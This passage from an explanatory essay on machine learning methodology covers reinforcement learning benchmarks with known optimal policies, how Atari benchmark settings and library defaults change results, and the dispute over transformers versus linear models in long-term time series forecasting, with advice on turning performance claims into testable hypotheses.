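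Large benchmarks have a transfer problem too. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that most of them don't map precisely to the mathematical problem that researchers define their algorithms for, so moving a technique from one set of environments to another also requires understanding what the technique depends on.

Jordan and colleagues still want benchmarks, but later in the process. Once controlled experiments have shown how an algorithm works, a benchmark can check that the idea also works in larger environments. This check needs fewer seeds because it supports a weaker claim, and it should include environments where the algorithm fails. They did not run such a check for their own findings about exploration.

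### Environments with a known best policy

The distance to the best policy could be computed because the grid was tiny. On most large benchmarks nobody knows the best policy, so a score can show that one agent beat another but not whether either is any good. Several papers from 2026 avoid this problem by choosing a policy first and then building an environment in which that policy is optimal.

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, use a randomly generated neural network as the best policy and reward the agent for matching it. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. If e is the average difference between the agent's action and the best one, the reward is

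4 × (0.25 − e), or zero if that is negative.

An agent that always picks 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average, so it earns nothing for that.

The experimenter can change one property of the task at a time: the number of dimensions in a state or an action, how often the agent receives its reward, how good an action must be to earn a reward, how easily an episode ends in failure, or how complicated the best policy is. Because the best action is known in every state, the experimenter can measure exactly how far the agent falls short at every step, including in states outside the range it trained on.

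Pleiss and colleagues tried three popular algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, with ten seeds each. PPO handled infrequent rewards best, but its performance dropped most when only very good actions earned a reward. SAC held up best as the state and action spaces grew, while TD3 did very well on simple tasks but declined fastest. Performance fell by 1.4% on average in states just outside the training range and by 5.1% in the most distant ones. The researchers presented these runs as a demonstration that the environments behave sensibly, not as discoveries. The design also rules out some questions, because the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward. An agent never has to pass up a small reward to reach a larger one, as it does in the four-room grid.

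Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, keep such trade-offs. They work with costs, which an agent should minimise, and begin by choosing V(s), the lowest total cost achievable from each state. They then solve for laws of motion that make this choice correct. The test is that for every state and action,

cost now + γ × expected V of the next state ≥ V(s),

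with equality for the action that the best policy takes. If this holds everywhere, no policy can do better.

They built a robot arm and a vehicle this way. An experimenter can vary the number of joints, the strength of the controls, the noise, or the delay between a command and its effect, and still know the best policy. The table gives the extra cost of five algorithms as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so zero is perfect.

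| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, same start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 58.5 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| PPO | 332 | 64.6 | 15.8 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

TD3 ranks first on the arm when episodes start in different positions, and last when they all start in the same one. The 95% intervals for the first column are wide (36 to 86 for TD3, 49 to 845 for PPO), so TD3's lead there is uncertain. Even the winners perform poorly, which a ranking alone would not show. TD3's cost in its best setting is about 60 times the minimum, and PPO's cost on the vehicle is about 17 times the minimum.

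Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the algorithms learn. TD3 and SAC reuse a store of past experience, which becomes more diverse when starting states vary, while PPO makes small changes based on recent experience, which suits a narrow range of states. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it by altering the store or the size of the changes. The vehicle results are also confounded because PPO and A2C received much more training there. The researchers doubt that the extra training explains the whole gap, and A2C's poor result supports their view.

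A known optimum also puts results from many environments on one scale, so they can be compared. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 160 generated control problems. Researchers trained PPO on 80 of them with one optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) and on the other 80 with a close variant. They measured the cost PPO reached on each problem relative to the lowest possible cost. The variance of the results was 2.59 times as large with one optimizer as with the other, a difference that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. Neither optimizer was uniformly better, but the choice affected how consistent the training was, which a comparison of average returns would have missed.

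Ouerdane and colleagues warn against turning such environments into leaderboards. Developers could tune their algorithms to the generator, and a good score might create false confidence that an agent is ready for use. They recommend using the environments to complement broader benchmarks and real-world tests.

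## Atari games: how the settings of a benchmark change the result

Most reinforcement learning researchers use existing environments instead of building custom ones. The one they use most often is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It connects a learning program to an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator produces 60 screens a second, the program chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and the reward is the change in the game's score. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so researchers could not have tailored them to a particular algorithm.

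Agents improved quickly on the Atari games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen how much reward each action is likely to bring. In 2013 DQN beat an expert player on three of seven games, and a later version played better than humans on 29 of 49. By 2020 other agents had passed human scores on all the games in the standard set. On a smaller set of 26 games, some agents now beat the human level on average after less than two hours of play. Many researchers therefore regard the benchmark as exhausted and have moved to others where gains come more easily.

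Pablo Samuel Castro of Google DeepMind disagrees in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, from October 2025. He accepts that the games may no longer be useful if the goal is to play Atari well, but researchers want methods that work on new problems. Most real uses of reinforcement learning, such as steering balloons in the stratosphere, needed a team of experts to adapt the methods. Castro thinks a familiar benchmark is useful for learning how algorithms react when their problem changes. Learning this requires knowing what problem the games pose, which depends on a handful of settings.

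### Settings that change the game

The first setting is the frame skip. An agent usually picks an action and the software repeats it for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. A longer skip rules out quick reactions, but it also puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward, which can make learning easier. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) attribute the good results of long skips to this trade-off. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) reports that one earlier study got its best results in the submarine game Seaquest with a skip of 180, or one decision every three seconds. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) reports that a skip of 30 is disastrous in Breakout, where the player has to get a paddle under a moving ball.

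Frame stacking gives the agent several recent images at once, usually four. A single image of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. This matters because most algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next. The console's full state is stored in 128 bytes of memory, and the screen shows only part of it. Castro therefore treats the games as partially observable and stacking as a partial fix.

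He trained DQN with different frame skips and frame stacks on five games, with five seeds each, and found that both settings could change its scores a great deal. He takes this as evidence that a single screen does not show the game's full state. The stacking result supports this claim better than the skipping result, since a longer skip would also change the difficulty of a fully visible game.

The third setting is the set of actions. In the shooting game Phoenix, several joystick positions do the same thing, so the software can cut the 18 actions to 8, and the agent doesn't have to find out which are duplicates. Most libraries do this by default. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle that turned smoothly, which the software reduces to left, right or neither. Castro found that using the reduced set could also have a large effect on DQN's scores. The experiments in *Is Deep Reinforcement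 Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used all 18 actions in every game.

Clipped rewards change what the agent is trying to achieve. Points vary enormously between games, so DQN's designers cut every reward to between −1 and 1, which let them use the same learning settings everywhere. Suppose an agent has time to hit either three 10-point targets or one 1,000-point target. With clipping, the three small targets are worth 3 and the large one is worth 1, so the agent learns the choice that scores 30 points instead of 1,000. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, compress the returns instead:

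h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where z is the return and ε is a small constant. Leaving out the last term, 30 becomes 4.6 and 1,000 becomes 30.6, so the agent still prefers the large target.

Finally, many games give the player several lives, and a training episode can end either when the game is over or when the agent loses a life. If episodes end at the loss of a life, the agent learns that it loses all later rewards by dying, whereas an agent that plays on after a death may be slow to learn what it lost. DQN's designers ended training episodes at the loss of a life but tested on whole games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, advise against ending episodes this way, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information and partly because it can lower scores.

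### Libraries that disagree

Castro found that ending episodes at the loss of a life could also have a large effect on DQN's results. Few researchers write this part of the software, so they often use a library's default. The option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3. Two teams could both report "DQN on Breakout" after training on different problems. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a subtler version, in which the game continues after a death but the agent receives the signal for the end of an episode, and concludes that such results are not comparable with others.

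An even less visible default affected a comparison by Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They ran the PPO algorithm from five libraries on 56 games, with the same settings and five runs per game. In three libraries, half of the runs beat the human reference score, while in the other two fewer than 15% did. The three better libraries still differed significantly from one another on nine games.

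The team found three differences in these libraries' code, removed each one, and ran the games again. Two of them, in how the network's updates were computed, had no effect. The third was the time limit. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped an episode after 108,000 frames (half an hour of play), while Baselines, the original implementation, allowed more. With the longer limit, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points on Atlantis, against 881,192 and 946,388 for the other two. With the 108,000-frame limit, it averaged 848,218. Matching the limits removed the significant differences on three of the nine games, and the differences on the other six remain unexplained.

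### A setting that exposes memorising

In the original emulator, the same actions from the start of a game always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues built a program called the Brute to do this. It replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change.

They also introduced "sticky actions", where at every frame the console has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. If the Brute's scores came from memorising, they should drop sharply under this setting, while agents that react to the screen should lose little. The table compares the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), which here used hand-designed features of the screen.

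| Agent | Asterix, predictable | Asterix, sticky | Space Invaders, predictable | Space Invaders, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

*Average scores after 50 million frames of training.*

The Brute went from first to last on both games. A leaderboard for the predictable version would have ranked it above DQN on these games without showing that its scores depended on that predictability.

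### DQN against Rainbow

Rankings can change even when every setting stays the same. Rainbow is DQN with six later improvements, so one would expect it to win. To compare agents across games, researchers usually convert each score to

(agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play),

where the human is a games tester whom DQN's designers employed. They then average over games and seeds. Castro did this for DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the games, again with five seeds, and which algorithm came first depended on the subset. Researchers often run only some of the games to save computing time, and they don't all pick the same ones.

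Other researchers have published subsets of five and ten games chosen to predict the ranking of algorithms on the full set. These subsets take less compute to run, but Castro objects that they still reduce each algorithm to one number.

The length of training matters too. Algorithms were usually trained for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play. In 2019, "Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" proposed a test of only 100,000 actions, just under two hours of play, and reported that a new algorithm, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on it. But Rainbow had been tuned for a run 500 times as long. Another team then retuned it for the short test, with more frequent updates among other changes, and it beat SimPLe.

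In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) varied 12 kinds of setting for two agents on 26 games, in about 108,000 training runs, and measured how much the ranking of each setting's values changed between conditions. For each value, they took the gap between its best and worst rank, divided it by the number of values minus one, and averaged the results over the values. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the gaps are 2, 0 and 2, and the score is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

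The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short training to long, and they carried over worst between games. The ranking of batch sizes in Kangaroo, for example, was nearly the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. Researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then report results on the whole set, so an algorithm's rank depends partly on which games they tuned on.

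### From a pattern across games to a test

Castro recommends that researchers state exactly which version of the problem they used, including the library and its options, and explain their choice of training length. Castro also recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing algorithms only on another. Finally, researchers should report the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, for both training and evaluation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away counts for less than 1% of its value in training but counts in full in the published score.

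Above all, he wants researchers to analyse results game by game and address hypotheses instead of claiming superiority. He suggests asking which games improved, whether those games have something in common, whether earlier papers saw the same pattern, and whether it holds when the settings change.

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for novelty, show how this could work. Counting visits worked on the four-room grid, but an Atari game has too many screens for that, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) estimates how familiar each screen is. The bonus brought the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where an agent can play for a long time without earning a point. This suggests the hypothesis that bonuses help where rewards are rare. If that is true, a bonus tuned on Montezuma's Revenge should also beat occasional random actions on other games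 with rare rewards, and should make little difference where rewards are common.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, added different exploration bonuses to the same Rainbow agent, tuned them only on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained for 200 million frames with five seeds. The bonuses worked on that game, where the 2016 method reached 5,000 points and random actions did poorly. The bonuses brought no visible gain on the other games with rare rewards, and random actions did clearly better on Gravitar. On the benchmark's five original tuning games, most of which have frequent rewards, the 2016 method did worse than random actions on every game except Seaquest.

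The hypothesis failed in that form. A bonus tuned separately for each game might still help, but it would not be a general method. The researchers offered a new explanation for earlier progress on the hard games, which had been labelled hard because DQN failed on them. Rainbow may do better because it learns more effectively from delayed rewards. Testing this would require an ablation of Rainbow on those games with the exploration method held fixed. A table of average scores would not have shown the original pattern or that it later failed.

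### Editing the games

Researchers can also get new tests from an old benchmark by altering the games. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent could locate the ball by watching its opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The game is no harder, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should fail.

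They made more than 200 such changes across 33 games and tested trained agents on some of them. They also had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version. The players' scores rose on 13 of the games. The most robust standard agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, and the others lost more.

These drops show that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but they don't always show which cue an agent relied on. A motionless opponent or a new colour also produces screens the agent never saw in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. The Pong experiment comes closest to isolating a cause, because it started from a specific guess about the paddle.

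Such experiments have become easier. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games so that researchers can change the rules with a few lines of code. An agent can play 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. In this study too, agents usually did worse on altered games.

### Do video games still matter?

Castro responds to the objection that language models, which millions of people use, have made video games irrelevant to research. He argues that these models rest on decades of academic work that wasn't aimed at building them, and that a field that concentrates on one kind of research may miss other breakthroughs. He also expects careful experiments on games to produce lessons for language models, which are trained partly by reinforcement learning.

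The first argument is a good reason to fund varied research, but it applies equally well to almost any topic. The third is more specific, though Castro doesn't name an Atari finding that has improved a language model. His case is stronger for reinforcement learning, because the games take little compute to run, researchers know them well, and some remain hard. Lintunen and Machado list ten games on which progress has been slow because they need long exploration or reward an action only much later.

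In *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), language models that can also read images played 20 Atari games, with the rules in the prompt. The game paused while a model chose its next actions, so slow answers were not penalised. Agents trained on a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where the team had such an agent. That comparison favours the specialised agents, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The results on why the models failed are more useful. The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and when the prompt contained a long record of play, they tended to repeat old sequences of actions whatever the screen showed.

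Fu and colleagues also gave every model exactly 30 seconds per run and restarted the game whenever it ended early. They did this because, when episodes ended with the agent's last life, a short instruction to survive could change both the length of play and the score in some games.

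## Forecasting: turning a claim of best performance into a hypothesis

Long-term forecasting also has a standard benchmark, and a dispute about it shows how a claim that a method is best can become a hypothesis. The data are time series, which are lists of measurements in time order, such as a customer's hourly electricity use. A forecasting program sees the last few hundred values, often only 96, and predicts the next 96 to 720. Most papers use the same nine or so datasets. Four record load and oil temperature in electrical transformers, and the others cover the electricity use of 321 customers, traffic on San Francisco freeways, German weather, exchange rates, and flu-like illness in the United States. The main score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

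Around 2021 the lowest reported errors came from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These are unrelated to the electrical transformers in the data. One of them, Informer, won a best-paper award at the 2021 AAAI conference, and the more elaborate Autoformer and FEDformer soon followed.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected a confound in these comparisons. The older methods forecast one step at a time, using each forecast as input for the next, so their errors accumulated over hundreds of steps. The transformers predicted all the steps at once. If that difference explained the transformers' lead, a very simple method that also predicts all the steps at once should do about as well.

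### One layer of weights

The team built a model in which each future value is a weighted sum of the past values:

forecast for step t = w(t,1) × x₁ + w(t,2) × x₂ + … + w(t,L) × x_L,

where L is the length of the history. With 336 past values and 96 future ones, the model has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights. A variant called DLinear first splits the history into a moving average and a remainder, and gives each its own weights. To forecast 720 steps from 96, DLinear needs about 140,000 weights and FEDformer 20.7 million.

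| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 (an electrical transformer, hourly) | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |

*Mean squared error for forecasts of 96 steps.*

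DLinear had a lower error than FEDformer in 35 of 36 comparisons across all nine datasets and four forecast lengths. On exchange rates, even a program that repeats the last value had a lower error than the transformers.

This comparison is also confounded, because the linear models saw 336 past values and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues wanted to show each kind of model at its best, and explained that linear models fit poorly with a short history while transformers tend to overfit a long one. But in another of their experiments, a plain linear model with 96 past values scored 0.400 on ETTh1, worse than FEDformer's 0.376, and it also trailed FEDformer at the other three forecast lengths. On exchange rates it scored 0.084 and kept its lead. The claim that linear models win everywhere therefore depends on how much history they get. The suspicion about the older baselines is better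 supported, since a trivial model that forecasts all the steps at once came close to the transformers or beat them.

### Does attention use the order of the past?

Zeng and colleagues also attributed the transformers' poor performance to their main component, self-attention. For each value in the input, the network scores how relevant every other value is, then averages them all with the scores as weights. An average is the same whatever order the values arrive in, so designers add a positional encoding, which labels each value with its place in the sequence, but the team argued that much of the order is still lost. This does limited harm in text, because a sentence often keeps its gist when a few words change places, but in a list of bare numbers the order is most of the information.

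The explanation led to two predictions. Shuffling the past values should hurt the linear model, which has a separate weight for each position, and should barely affect the transformers. A longer history should help the linear model and do little for the transformers.

| Model | Change in error after shuffling, exchange rates | Change in error after shuffling, ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | +27% | +81% |
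| FEDformer | −0.1% | +73% |
| Autoformer | +0.1% | +57% |
| Informer | −0.1% | +2% |

*Averages over four forecast lengths, with five runs each.*

The first prediction held on exchange rates but failed on ETTh1 for two of the three transformers, where FEDformer and Autoformer lost nearly as much accuracy as the linear model. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to components borrowed from classical time-series analysis, such as FEDformer's frequency processing, which can pick up a daily cycle. Informer's insensitivity to order on ETTh1 is weak evidence, because its error was already 0.97 with the values in the right order, against 0.40 for the linear model, so it had learned little that reordering could disrupt. When the team removed Informer's positional encoding, its error on the traffic data rose from 0.72 to 1.04, so it was making some use of position there.

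On the exchange-rate data, the linear model had a lower error even with shuffled input (0.133 at 96 steps) than FEDformer had with the values in order (0.161). Losing the order therefore can't be the only reason FEDformer did worse.

To test the second prediction, the team varied the length of the history from 24 to 720 steps on the hourly data. As the history grew, the linear models' errors fell substantially on most datasets, while the transformers' errors mostly stayed level, fluctuated or rose. An exception was exchange rates, where a longer history did not help the linear models, perhaps because the extra prices were mostly noise.

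Finally, the team simplified Informer in stages. On ETTh1, with forecasts of 96 steps, the full network's error was 0.865. Replacing attention with linear layers reduced it to 0.613, removing most of the other parts reduced it to 0.454, and using only a single linear layer reduced it to 0.400.

### Replies that narrowed the hypothesis

*Curse of Attention* (2024) reports a rival explanation, that transformers overfit because their attention weights depend on the data. A linear layer applies the same weights to every input, but attention computes new ones for each, which gives it more ways to fit noise. The results of dismantling Informer fit both explanations, because the layer that replaced attention has fixed weights and also treats each position separately.

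Other researchers redesigned the transformer. *Position: There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. PatchTST, from 2023, cuts each series into patches and treats each patch as one element. If 336 hourly values become 14 daily patches, attention compares days instead of hours. The order within a day is preserved because each hour has its own weight in the patch's description. PatchTST beat all the earlier transformers and lost to DLinear only occasionally. iTransformer, from 2024, turns the whole history of one variable into a single element. Attention then compares variables, such as temperature and humidity, which have no inherent order.

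These designs refute the 2022 objection as a claim about transformers in general, but not for networks like Informer, which treat every time step as a separate element. *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* narrows the question to self-attention alone and proposes CATS, a transformer that uses only cross-attention, in which the future steps draw directly on the past.

*ReNF* (2025) moves away from attention. Its Variance Reduction Hypothesis is that a forecaster must produce several forecasts and combine them to reduce its uncertainty, and a simple network built on this idea beat recent complex models on nearly all the benchmarks. The hypothesis implies that most of the gain should come from the first few forecasts, because averaging k forecasts would divide the variance by k if their errors were independent. A table of wins cannot show how the error changes with k.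 The experiments also used only one seed.

### Choosing the datasets, choosing the winner

The newer models all did well in their own papers. According to Brigato and colleagues, PatchTST had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of its comparisons, TimeMixer in up to 93.8% and TimeXer in 85.7%. iTransformer had the lowest error in 33.3%, which became 71.4% once its designers averaged the four electrical-transformer datasets into one. If these results reflect steady progress, the newest models should also have the lowest error in tests run by other researchers.

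Brigato and colleagues ran such a test with these four models and DLinear on 14 datasets. They tried 40 combinations of settings in each search, trained more than 3,500 networks, and ran the best settings with three seeds. The models' average ranks for squared error ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, and five equally good models would all average 3. iTransformer had the lowest average error, but most of its lead came from a single dataset of brain recordings, MotorImagery.

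| Model | Average error, 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 |

*TimeMixer is missing because its training went wrong on the exchange rates.*

Leaving out a dataset, which is also the idea behind Oh's breakdown check, cut iTransformer's lead here from 0.14 to 0.01. On six of the datasets, the top model also depended on which forecast length the researchers left out. TimeXer came first without the 96-step or the 192-step forecasts, DLinear without the 336-step ones, and iTransformer without the 720-step ones.

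Researchers who choose their own datasets can make even a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a classification method that discards the first quarter of each series. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets picked for the demonstration, but results on the full archive showed it to be a bad idea. *Cherry-picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) found that testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of declaring the wrong algorithm best by about 40%, and that recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical methods were.

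The baseline's settings can also decide the winner. Several papers gave every model the same settings, including a history of 96 steps, and reported an error of about 0.196 for DLinear on 96-step weather forecasts. DLinear's designers had warned that it underfits with a history shorter than 336 steps. Brigato and colleagues tuned it and got 0.168, so a new model with an error of 0.18 would beat the untuned DLinear but lose to the tuned one. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that most methods are compared using a 96-step history, and *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) still fixes the history at that length.

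Brigato and colleagues then built iPatch, a model that combines patches with attention across variables. It had the best average rank of the six models, but when they ran a Friedman test, which checks whether the models' ranks differ by more than chance would produce, the p-value was 0.95. In pairwise comparisons, the only difference they called significant was iPatch's 11 wins in 14 against iTransformer, with a p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, and this was one of 15 comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

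Their tests could also miss real differences. With 14 datasets, a model needs at least 12 wins over a rival for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A model that would beat its rival on 70% of all datasets would win that many only about one time in six. The study gives good reason to doubt the published wins, but it can't establish that the models are equally good.

### Pretrained models

The group's updated paper, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion. As its title indicates, the claim applies only to supervised models, which train on the dataset they will forecast. It doesn't cover pretrained models, which learn from a large collection of other series and then forecast a new one with little or no further training.

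Researchers now treat pretrained forecasting models as a separate class. *TimeExpert* (2025) compares its ordinary version with ten models trained on each dataset, and its pretrained version with five other pretrained models: Timer, Moirai, Chronos, TimesFM and Time-MoE. TSFM-Bench, the forecasting leaderboard in Oh's 2026 audit, compares such models, and 62% to 75% of the pairs on it failed at least one of Oh's checks. So the ranking of the top pretrained models is no more settled than that of the top supervised models.

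Pretraining also reopens a question that Zeng and colleagues asked in 2022, whether transformers did badly for lack of data. They found that cutting the traffic data to a single year usually lowered the errors. That experiment only removed data, so it provides little evidence about a network trained on thousands of other series. But pretraining introduces a new confound, because the standard datasets are public and a model may have memorized them during pretraining.

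### Four steps from a claim to a hypothesis

The dispute suggests a procedure for rewriting a claim. Take the claim that PatchTST is better because of its patches.

1. **State the mechanism and its scope.** Patches lower the error because they preserve the order of neighbouring values, on hourly series with a daily cycle.
2. **Derive a prediction that fails if the mechanism is absent.** "PatchTST will beat DLinear" won't do, because better tuning could produce the same result. A better prediction is that the error will rise if the experimenter shuffles the values inside every patch, with a new random order each time.
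3. **Choose a control that should show no effect.** The experimenter rearranges the values inside every patch in one fixed way, the same in training and testing. Each hour still has its own weight, so the network can learn the new arrangement and the error should stay where it was.
4. **Fix the result that would count against the claim.** The designers might decide that a rise of less than 5% in step 2 refutes it, and that a rise of more than 1% in step 3 makes the test invalid. They should write this down before the run, which is the purpose of preregistration.

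Zeng and colleagues carried out the first two steps but planned no control, although the exchange rates turned out to serve as one in the longer-history test. They also set no threshold, so when shuffling raised FEDformer's error on ETTh1 by 73%, they could still conclude that transformers don't preserve order well, because the linear model's error had risen more, by 81%. If they had said in advance that a rise of more than 10% would count against their claim, they would have had to restrict it to Informer or to data without a clear cycle.

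Diaz-Rodriguez describes much the same sequence, from idea to signature to tailored experiment. An idea is a claim about how a system behaves or why, with a stated scope. Its signature is the measurable pattern the idea predicts in a realistic model, and the tailored experiment looks for that pattern. One of the paper's examples is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels. The idea is that mixup makes a network behave almost linearly between examples. The signature is that the network's output changes roughly in a straight line as one picture blends into another, and the experiment measures the output along the way.

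Diaz-Rodriguez also describes a hypothetical study of "topic inertia", the idea that a language model sticks more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the similarity between prompt and answer rises as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). A flat or falling trend would falsify the idea, and a network without attention serves as the negative control. To the objection that the trend has dips, Diaz-Rodriguez replies that noisy data need only show the pattern on average. To the objection that the models are old, the reply is that a larger experiment would cost more without revealing more about the mechanism. The second reply is fair as long as the claim stays within its scope. The first leaves room for excuses unless the researcher says beforehand how large a dip would be too large, which is why the procedure needs its fourth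 step.

### Which kind of claim is it?

Qiu's ladder of claims, proposed for image processing, is useful for checking how far the evidence reaches. Here it is for DLinear:

| Kind of claim | The claim | The evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | DLinear's error on Electricity is 0.140 | Measured |
| Comparative | DLinear beats FEDformer | 35 of 36 comparisons, with unequal histories |
| Mechanistic | FEDformer loses because attention discards the order | Supported on exchange rates, contradicted on ETTh1 |
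| Generalisation | DLinear also does well on other data | About level with newer models on 14 datasets |
| Progress on the real problem | DLinear helps people who rely on forecasts | None in these experiments |

Qiu asks for new evidence at every step. He also points out that a method is "state of the art" only relative to a dataset, a metric, a set of resources, and a date. An abstract that specifies all four makes a comparative claim that others can check.

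A hypothesis need not be about a mechanism. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) list several forms in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*. Some concern a single method, for example that it needs more than a certain amount of data to work, as in the remark that DLinear needs at least 336 past steps. Others compare two methods, for example that they perform similarly, that one is a given number of times faster, that each is more robust in a different setting, or that one always performs at least as well as the other. Whatever the form, the researcher has to define the setting and words like "similar".

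Most claims of best performance resemble the last form, which is the easiest to refute. DLinear's single loss to FEDformer, on one of the electrical-transformer datasets, would refute such a claim for DLinear. The form with two settings is often more useful. For example, two earlier benchmark studies recommended transformers for series with clear patterns and linear models for series without them. Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear on one dataset of each kind, and PatchTST won on both. This is evidence against the advice, but two datasets are too few to refute it.

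### Three abstract sentences, rewritten

Many abstracts contain a sentence like this invented one: "Our transformer captures long-range dependencies and achieves state-of-the-art results on nine datasets." The nine results are not evidence that the model captures long-range dependencies. A testable hypothesis could be that, on hourly traffic data, the model's forecasts depend on values more than four days old. To test it, the experimenter gives the model 336 hours of history and shuffles the oldest 240 in every input. If the hypothesis is true, the error should rise by at least 5%, because traffic has a weekly cycle and the shuffled part contains the same day of the previous week. The same shuffling should not change the error on exchange rates, where a longer history didn't help the linear models. If the error rises there too, the network may simply handle shuffled input badly. The experimenter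 should also run the test on DLinear, because the claim is less interesting if a linear model uses the old values just as well.

The second comes from *TVNet* (2025), which describes a forecasting network built on convolution, a small filter that slides along the series and combines neighbouring values. TVNet beat most existing models on nine datasets, and the paper concludes that the design improves forecasting "via convolution". The comparison alone does not show that convolution is the cause. A testable version of the claim is that TVNet's lead over a plain linear model comes from combining neighbouring values, and disappears when those values are no longer neighbours. The experimenter can test this by rearranging the positions of the past values in one fixed way, for both training and testing. This keeps all the information but makes the filter combine unrelated hours. The plain linear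 model is the control. It has one weight per position and does not depend on which positions are adjacent, so it can learn the new arrangement as easily as the old one. If TVNet keeps more than half of its lead, the explanation is wrong. The fixed rearrangement was the control for PatchTST but is the treatment here, because the two claims are about different things.

The third is from *Time-LLM* (2023), whose system feeds time series into a small version of the language model Llama without changing Llama. *Time-LLM* reports the best results in 36 of 40 cases and takes this as a sign of the "considerable potential" of language models as forecasters. But 36 wins against other designs can't show that Llama's training on text helps to predict electricity use or the weather, which is the claim that matters. The rewritten sentence is: "In long-term forecasting, replacing Llama with a small network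 trained only on the forecasting data raises the error by at least 5% on most of the eight benchmarks." Both versions should get the same tuning, and the rest of the system should stay as it is. For the control, the experimenter swaps Llama for another text-trained model of similar size, which should make little difference. If the small network does as well as Llama, the system may still be a good forecaster, but its success would not be evidence that language models are good forecasters.

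## Language models: test questions that separate ability from shortcuts

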